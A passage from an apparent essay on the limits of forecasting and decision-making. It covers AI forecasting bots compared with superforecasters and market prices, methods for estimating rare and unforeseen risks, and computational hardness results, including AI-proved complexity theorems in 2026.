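Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest of fifty or sixty questions that is open to anyone. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reports that a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 contest. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer contest. AI systems took first and second place when it ended in September. No AI had won before, as the news agency AFP notes in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

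This is weaker evidence than the tournaments against professionals. With so few questions and so many entrants, the winner needs luck as well as skill, and the people in the cup compete individually. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has reason to present them favorably. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain why bots keep finishing near the top.

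### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares AI systems with superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, the market questions, come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. A system from the company Cassi AI now also ranked above them on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

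ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always saying 50 per cent earns 50 and always being certain and right earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, puts superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialised AI systems at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and language models without special tuning at a little over 61. He observes that all of them are a long way from omniscience, but even a perfect reader of the available evidence would probably score below 100. We can't tell from these scores how far below. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so if a perfect reader would average a Brier score of 0.09, the highest reachable index is 70 and the leaders have almost reached it, whereas an average of 0.04 would put the limit at 80 and leave them far to go.

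Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. They usually discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. AI systems answer new questions every two weeks, so the institute has to estimate how hard those are compared with the old ones. The institute warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

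Some superforecasters had raised another problem in a survey the institute published in February. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports one superforecaster's point that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these objections, but they are sound. They mean that ForecastBench shows parity with superforecasters working alone two years ago, which is easier to reach than parity with a current team. The Metaculus tournaments provide some of the missing evidence.

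### Forecasters and market prices

ForecastBench's organisers gave the superforecasters the market price for each market question, and many AI systems get it too. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of 36 per cent, which anyone could copy. Good Judgment mentions an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

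*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post from August, tested whether forecasters added any information to the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would look significantly better by luck.

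Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. Others had singled out these two before Dominus did the analysis, so it is reasonable to test each separately, and each then passes the ordinary significance test. If either lead is real, the market's error was not the lowest achievable.

The 442 fell short of the price on the day their forecasts were due. Dominus describes the test, not quite correctly, as a comparison with the price in the prompt, which was ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. On the public leaderboard, about a quarter of entries score above someone who copied the older price, though some of those may have been lucky or looked up a newer price.

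The objection is strongest against ordinary language models. When the institute ran its own baseline models without showing them the market price, they typically scored 51.5 on the market questions, hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it, so nearly all their apparent skill came from the market. The leading systems do much more research than these baselines, but they and the superforecasters may still have tied partly because both started from the same market price. Half the prices were also within five points of 0 or 100 per cent, which left forecasters little to add on those questions.

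The *Financial Times* found that an AI system, which relied heavily on market-based estimates, forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Good Judgment replies that its superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. It cites September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and the market-implied probability was in the low 90s per cent. They were right, but a forecast of 92 per cent would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one such success is little evidence of greater skill.

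### A shared limit or a crossing point

AI forecasters may have matched the best human forecasters because both are close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be, or they may be passing people on the way to much better scores. Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of their forecasting prediction. He proposed waiting to see whether AI scores level off, and expected a clear answer within two years.

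The bot team gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. The last change is far too small to distinguish from chance, and two close results are not enough to show that progress has levelled off. With about 100 shared questions, a tournament measures the gap to within about 3.6 points. Combining four tournaments would narrow that to about 1.8, so a steady two-point lead would take more than a year to detect.

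Even a lasting tie would not prove that people are near the floor. Metaculus scores the bots against professionals who can use AI for research. If the professionals rely on AI more as it improves, the two teams could stay level while both keep getting better. Both may also have improved in earlier tournaments. A bot that Metaculus built on GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 three tournaments later, which suggests that its rivals had improved a lot. Yet the professionals' lead over the bots did not shrink. Metaculus thinks the professionals had improved too, mainly by learning to work together, which would mean they were not at the floor when they started.

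The organisers could separate these possibilities by adding a team of professionals who don't use AI.

| Later results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The bots' lead grows over several tournaments | The professionals were well above the floor, and AI has passed them |
| The bots tie with professionals who use AI but beat those who don't | People keep up by using AI |
| All three stay level, even with better models and more time for research | All three are near the floor for the evidence they can get |

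Disagreement between forecasters can also show, without new tournaments, that they have not reached the floor. When two forecasters give different probabilities, the Brier score of their average forecast is lower than the average of their two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the probabilities. If two equally good forecasters always differ by 20 percentage points, each could improve by 0.01 by switching to the average, so neither is at the floor.

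By this test, the two Metaculus teams had converged by spring 2026. The confidence interval for the gap between their scores was less than half as wide as a year earlier, with about the same number of questions, so the gap must have varied much less from question to question. The spread implies that merging their forecasts would have scored less than one point above the average of the two teams' scores. We would expect this if both teams were near the floor, but also if both were reading the same news and watching the same markets.

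De Neufville offers more direct evidence that bots can still improve. Some can't read web pages that people read easily, and some are overconfident or make mistakes with probabilities. He also thinks speed matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which were public but which most forecasters would have gone without. The floor on forecasting error may therefore be much higher when using only what a person can read in two days than when using everything that is public.

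### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Someone making a decision often needs to know what will happen *if* she acts. The mayor wants to know how likely the next town is to keep its promise if she pays for its shelters, and how likely if she doesn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers he spoke to thought that AI systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

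Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead in the same way as the records on drugs A and B, because mayors may prefer to pay neighbours who are reliable anyway. Alexander suggests that AI systems could isolate the effect of the money by forecasting hundreds of combinations of circumstances, more than anyone would ask a person to forecast. Nobody has yet shown how well this method works.

The institute is studying the question with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They then know how often each result follows, so, unlike in politics, they can calculate the floor and measure how far above it each forecaster is.

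### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters have done badly at forecasting AI itself. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that by July. Todd includes his own forecasts among the failures. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September.

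Superforecasters even underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with them. In the February 2026 survey, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028. The experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. AI systems matched the superforecasters' score in July 2026.

Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and that it solved one in September. One such surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. A long run of errors in the same direction is harder to excuse, although these errors are not independent, because a single misjudgement about the pace of AI would produce all of them.

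Todd's comparison also shows that some of the superforecasters' error on this subject was avoidable. Company leaders had inside knowledge, but many of the outside experts had much the same public evidence as the superforecasters and interpreted it better. Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about geopolitics, where events may be more random, but the example shows that an excellent general record doesn't put a forecaster near the error floor on every topic.

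### Predicting individual lives

Large amounts of data have not made individual lives easy to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information on each of about 4,000 families, covering the child's birth to age 9.

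The organisers scored predictions by R², the proportion by which a set of predictions reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

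This does not prove that the floor is high, because a few thousand families may be too few to reveal which of 13,000 variables matter, and the surveys left out much of each family's life. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They distinguish between errors due to information missing from the data and errors in learning from the data, and expect many life outcomes to stay hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Savcisens and colleagues had more success in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023) with a model similar to a language model, trained on records covering the population of Denmark. It predicted early deaths much better than earlier methods. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes, school grades and early death.

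High scores in this field also need checking for information that would not be available when the forecast is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

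Weak predictions can still improve decisions. Suppose 5 per cent of families face eviction, and a model can identify a group, one tenth of all families, whose risk is 15 per cent. Although the model's R² would be only about 0.02, a charity with time to visit 100 families could use it to reach 15 who need help instead of 5. The other 85 would get an unnecessary visit, which would do them little harm. But if a landlord used the same model to turn tenants away, 85 of every 100 families rejected would be refused a home even though they would not have been evicted.

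## Risk appraisal: rare and unforeseen dangers

A charity that predicts evictions soon learns how good its model is, because some families lose their homes every year. A mayor cannot check an estimate of the risk that her town's sea wall will collapse in the same way, because the wall has not failed in its 100 years. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

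If the wall has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year and the years are independent, the chance of a century without a collapse is (1 − p)^100. For a yearly risk of 3 per cent, that chance is just under 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally rule out a risk only if it would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely, so from the wall's record we can rule out yearly risks above about 3 per cent, but not lower ones.

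If an event hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly risk is unlikely to be above roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out a yearly risk of one in a million would therefore take about three million years without the event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, who count operations instead of years, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

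Suppose a collapse would cost 1,000, and reinforcing the wall, at 7 a year, would prevent it. Reinforcement is worth paying for if the yearly risk of collapse is above 0.7 per cent. The record is consistent with any risk from 0 to 3 per cent, so it cannot show whether reinforcement is worth paying for.

The 3 per cent is the upper limit of the risk consistent with the record, not the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits out of caution can backfire. For example, a new type of wall with a clean record of only 20 years has an upper limit of 14 per cent. A mayor who compared the limits would prefer the old wall even if everything engineers know about concrete favoured the new one.

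Assuming complete ignorance doesn't work well either. Two standard ways of expressing ignorance as a starting probability lead to estimates of about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent after 100 years without a collapse, and only the higher estimate would justify reinforcing the wall. Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from what people already know. If similar walls elsewhere have collapsed about once in every 1,000 years of use, the town's century without a collapse only lowers the estimate to about 1 in 1,100, because most of the useful information comes from the other walls.

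### Heavy-tailed losses

Past losses are a poor guide to future ones when a few huge events make up most of the total. Statisticians call such losses *heavy-tailed*. Suppose 99 floods in 100 cost a town 1 unit each, and the other costs 1,000. The true average is about 11. A record of 50 floods has a 61 per cent chance of including no big one, and its average is then 1. With one big flood the average is 21, and with more it is higher still, so no record of 50 floods can have an average close to 11.

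Epidemics follow this pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. Their estimates imply that, among the largest epidemics, those ten times as deadly are only about four times as rare. The deadlier epidemics therefore kill more people in total, even though there are fewer of them.

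If that pattern continued without limit, the average death toll would be infinite. But an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, and with this cap Cirillo and Taleb estimate an average of about 7 million, over 40 per cent more than the recorded average. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the same method to 565 wars and estimates that the true average is at least 1.5 times the recorded one. These corrections are rough. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to establish the shape of the tail, and medicine and travel have changed a great deal since 429 BC.

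Heavy tails also limit what forecasting tournaments can measure. Two forecasters who both give a 2 per cent chance of a new pandemic next year will get the same Brier score, even if one expects it to kill 100,000 people and the other 100 million. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and his co-authors, argues that a small error in a probability can accompany an unlimited error in the size of the loss. Organisers could ask separate questions about a million deaths, ten million and a hundred million, but the worst outcomes are so rare that it could take centuries to find out who forecasts them better.

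### When the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong

For some dangers there is no record at all, so scientists calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

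Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

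A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists also make serious errors, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7.

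Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists calculated that its chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument when the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but anyone who examines that record must live on a planet that survived, however dangerous such collisions are.

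After correcting the flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Their result shows the weakest point in the argument of Ord and colleagues, which is that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. If the risk given a flaw is only one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that the risk given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate, but they think anyone who sets it very low should have to defend it. Their argument is strongest when there is a separate reason for fear, such as conditions that have never existed before. They say it doesn't apply to dropping a pencil, because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

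A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. Theory suggests that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. Even if that was wrong, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in a billion, but arguments that share an assumption give less protection.

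### Dangers that nobody has thought of

A probability estimate divides 100 per cent among listed possibilities, so a danger that isn't on the list gets nothing. Suppose the mayor gives next year an 80 per cent chance of no flood, 15 per cent of a flood from the sea and 5 per cent of one from the river. If nobody has told her about an old dam in the hills, her estimate leaves out the chance of a flood from the dam failing.

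Dominitz and Manski define intelligence as the ability to draw up such a list realistically. They admit that "realistic" is vague and that research in abstract decision theory treats the list as entirely subjective, so their definition doesn't provide a way to measure the skill.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for what to do when a new possibility turns up. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence eliminates some possibilities and the rest keep their relative odds. In *reverse Bayesianism* the list grows, and the old possibilities again keep their relative odds. If the mayor learns about the dam and gives a dam burst a 4 per cent chance, she multiplies each old figure by 0.96:

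| Possibility | Before she hears of the dam | After |
|---|---|---|
| No flood | 80% | 76.8% |
| Flood from the sea | 15% | 14.4% |
| Flood from the river | 5% | 4.8% |
| Dam burst | not on the list | 4% |

A flood from the sea is still three times as likely as one from the river. But the rule doesn't determine the 4 per cent figure, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge, so the mayor would have to get it from an engineer.

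The rule also fails in some cases. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner enter a best friend's house after claiming to be working late. An affair seems much more likely than an innocent friendship, until somebody mentions that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. A party would be an innocent explanation for the evidence, so this new possibility should change the relative odds of the old ones. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by first revising the list of possibilities and then extending beliefs to cover it. Steele and Stefánsson reject a related two-step defence as artificial. In practice, a mayor who hears of a new danger should reconsider her old evidence before she rescales any probabilities.

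A decider can also prepare for surprises before knowing what they are. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome called "none of the above" to the list. They give the example of a choice between an established medicine and a newer, more effective one, either of which might have unforeseen side effects. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a similar idea to value an action:

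value = (1 − s) × expected value of known outcomes + s × value of unknown outcomes

where *s* is the weight on a surprise. Suppose the known effects are worth 60 for the new medicine and 50 for the old one, and the chance of a surprise is 2 per cent for the new one and 0.1 per cent for the old. If a surprise is worth −100, the new medicine wins by 56.8 to 49.9. If it is worth −1,000, the old one wins by 49.0 to 38.8.

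Records can help estimate the first of these numbers. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. If 4 of the town's last 100 emergencies were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 4 per cent. The method doesn't estimate how bad that emergency would be.

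### Substitutes for a long record

People who understand how a disaster happens can estimate its risk from few examples. There has been one influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 in roughly 300 years, which by itself is compatible with a yearly risk of anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.9 per cent. *Pandemic risk* reports that modelling for the insurance industry narrowed this to between 0.5 and 1 per cent, though the narrower range depends on the model being right.

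Simulation can go much further. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) estimated the odds of extreme heat waves in France and the US Midwest using 400 runs of a climate model. At regular intervals, an AI system forecast which runs were heading for extreme heat. The program copied those runs, stopped those less likely to produce it, and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The results were accurate even for heat waves that come once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for those that come at least once in about 50 years. The AI system on its own was inaccurate even for once-a-decade events.

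The estimates were "accurate" in the sense that they matched 50,000 ordinary runs of the same climate model. Lancelin and colleagues state that they did not test how well the model's extremes match the real world's. The formula for flawed arguments shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 per cent. A calculated risk of 1 in 50,000 then rises to about 1 in 8,300.

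Simulations can also help identify dangers to add to the list. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell lower than Sandy's. They found similar results for four other hurricanes. A mayor can use such a simulated storm to test an evacuation plan, but finding one does not establish how likely it is to occur.

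Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found mixed results for AI weather models on extremes, where one might expect them to fail because they learn from past weather. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm locations better than a leading physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which is a serious fault when judging whether a wall will hold.

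Near-misses are a third substitute. Suppose the town floods badly only if its gates, pumps and wall all fail in the same year, and each fails in one year out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in 1,000 years, and exactly two about three times a century. If the town recorded 12 double failures in the last century, the safeguards probably share a weakness, and the true risk of a flood is well above 1 in 1,000. The town can learn this without ever having flooded badly. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing a theory's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with what has happened.

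People have to interpret near-misses correctly, however. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a risk of up to about 12 per cent a flight. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after several of those flights, and some argued against launching *Challenger* in the cold. Their managers took the earlier safe returns as a sign that the damage was tolerable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers had no large trials to consult, and argues that rough expert judgement is unavoidable when a decision can't wait.

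### What better reasoning could reduce

A superintelligence that knew only that the wall had stood for 100 years could not rule out a 3 per cent risk either. It could use other knowledge to improve its estimate, but by how much depends on the source of the uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | What better reasoning could do | What needs new observations |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in a calculation | Find and correct it | Nothing |
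| A known process missing from a model | Realise that it might matter | Measuring its effect, if nobody has |
| A process unknown to science | Notice what current theory fails to explain | Finding and testing the process |
| Too few large losses on record | Find comparable cases and learn more from near-misses | Learning how often the largest losses occur |
| A danger missing from the list | Infer it from known facts | Discovering dangers that no known fact points to |

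Recognizing a danger often takes both better reasoning and new observations. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever, a link the doctors had not considered. The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had proposed in 1881 that mosquitoes carried the disease, but most doctors doubted it until US Army researchers let infected mosquitoes bite volunteers in 1900. A better reasoner might have taken Finlay's idea seriously and designed a decisive experiment years earlier, but would still have needed the results to know whether he was right.

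## Choice: finding the best option, and cases where no option is best

A decision-maker can see a danger coming, understand it and estimate its probability correctly, and still be unable to work out the best response. Suppose one bus has to collect residents from 20 villages and take them to a shelter before the storm. The mayor wants the shortest route and knows every distance exactly, so more evidence wouldn't help her. But the bus could visit the villages in about 2.4 billion billion orders.

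### How the number of plans grows

If a plan has n steps and each step allows b actions, there are b^n possible plans. With three actions per step, there are 59,049 ten-step plans and about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans. The bus driver has 20 villages to choose from at the first stop, 19 at the second and so on, so there are 20 × 19 × … × 1 possible orders for visiting them.

In 1962 Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, described a method that avoids most of the work. Once the bus has been to a certain set of villages and is standing in one of them, the order of the earlier stops no longer affects the rest of the trip, so a program can keep only the shortest route to that point. The method takes about n² × 2^n steps. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion routes, or does a billion steps, per second.

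| Villages | Trying every order | The 1962 method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 20 | 77 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | about 10³¹ years | 20 days |
| 60 | about 10⁶⁵ years | 130,000 years |

For 20 villages, the better method saves far more time than any likely improvement in hardware would. But its work still roughly doubles with each extra village, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more in the same time. Computer scientists call this routing problem the *travelling salesman problem*. The best known algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps for n villages, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity.

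### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Researchers classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the problem's size, n. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the two best-known classes. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that fast. If someone proposes a route of under 100 kilometres, anyone can check it by adding up the distances, but finding one may be much harder. The bus problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

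Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the Computational Complexity blog on December 3, 2026. If the experts are right, no reasoner can use an ordinary computer to find the shortest route quickly in every case. Most expect the same to hold for quantum computers, though P ≠ NP alone would not prove it.

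This limit applies only to methods that must be fast, exact and reliable on every possible map. Real maps are often easier. In 2006 a team including David Applegate and William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP, but only through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle the cases people care about.

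The mayor can also settle for a route that is nearly the shortest, and she can be sure of finding one at most twice as long as the best. The best route is a network of roads that connects every stop, so the shortest such network can be no longer than that route. A computer can find this network quickly, and the bus can reach every village and end at the shelter by driving along each of its roads at most twice. In 1976 Nicos Christofides improved the guarantee for round trips to one and a half times the best, and in practice good programs usually come within a few per cent of the shortest route.

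For some problems, even close approximation is NP-hard. Suppose no junction in the town joins more than three streets, and the town wants to post guards at junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always stay below 145/144 of the smallest possible number of guards, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026). The proof doesn't rule out a fast method that never uses more than one extra guard for every 144 needed.

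### Hardness assumptions in 2026

Many claims about the limits of computing rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in several of them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, AI systems disproved three well-known assumptions and proved a fourth. Gasarch, who had believed all four, summarizes the results in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

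| Problem | What most experts assumed | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT: can n yes-or-no variables satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them? | The time needed grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero | False |
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | No method is substantially faster than n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| APSP: what is the shortest route between every pair of n places? | No method is substantially faster than n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough, for whole-number distances |
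| Unique Games: how many of a set of linked constraints can hold at once? | Even a poor approximation can be extremely hard | True |

The three disproofs changed the theory a lot but barely changed the practical limits. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1.6 per cent less than n². The new 3-SAT method replaces the n in 2^n with a multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). If that multiple is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when there are about 10⁷⁷ variables. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that a simpler disproof followed within a month, but Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. The 3-SAT result also gives nothing new for the mayor's bus problem, because translating it into 3-SAT makes it much larger.

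OpenAI's Unique Games proof strengthens the limits on approximation. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how researchers rushed to publish their own partial results before OpenAI released it. One consequence applies to a mayor who must split volunteers into two shifts when some pairs refuse to work together, and who wants to separate as many of these pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each volunteer separates half of these pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the best achievable number. Aaronson notes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that OpenAI also proved the best possible hardness result for this problem directly. If P ≠ NP, 87.8 per cent is the highest guarantee any fast method can offer, though a method may do better on most actual groups.

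One new limit does not depend on any unproved assumption. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81. OpenAI proved in October that the exponent can be brought as close to 2.25 as one likes, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) records, and in November that it cannot go lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident the exponent would be 2. They had underestimated the problem's difficulty, while most experts had slightly overestimated the difficulty of 3SUM.

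Anthropic and OpenAI also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P ≠ NP, because algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may be much weaker than ordinary computers. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. The 3-SAT result had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95.

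Fortnow thinks we are running out of real problems, apart from codebreaking, for which we would still need P = NP. The remark was offhand, but the difference between routes and codes supports it. A bus route 2 per cent longer than the best is almost as good, but a key that is 2 per cent wrong won't decrypt the message. People who design codes also choose hard cases on purpose, whereas nobody designs roads to make routes hard to plan. NP-hardness is therefore a serious limit when only an exact answer will do or an opponent sets the problem. In other cases, it often makes little difference to a good planner.

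### What games reveal about headroom

Gasarch's list of NP-complete problems (the hardest problems within NP) includes deciding whether the next player can win from a given position in the board game Settlers of Catan. Such results apply to versions of a game that can grow without limit, but a real board has a fixed size. For a few real games, researchers have computed perfect or nearly perfect play, which can be compared directly with how people play.

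Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, after 18 years of on-and-off computing, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ positions, because proving that one side can always draw requires finding just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in some 45 years, so the best human play was already close to perfect.

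Perfect play means something different in poker, where the cards are hidden. In two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, a player who follows the right mixture of betting and bluffing cannot lose on average if the players take turns going first. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, computed a strategy so close to this that even an ideal opponent would win less than a thousandth of the standard opening bet per hand, or under a cent if that bet is $10. They calculated that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the strategy from a perfect one. But a perfect strategy in this sense protects against the strongest possible opponent and does not always win the most against weaker ones. Someone who bluffs constantly would earn more against a player who folds too often.

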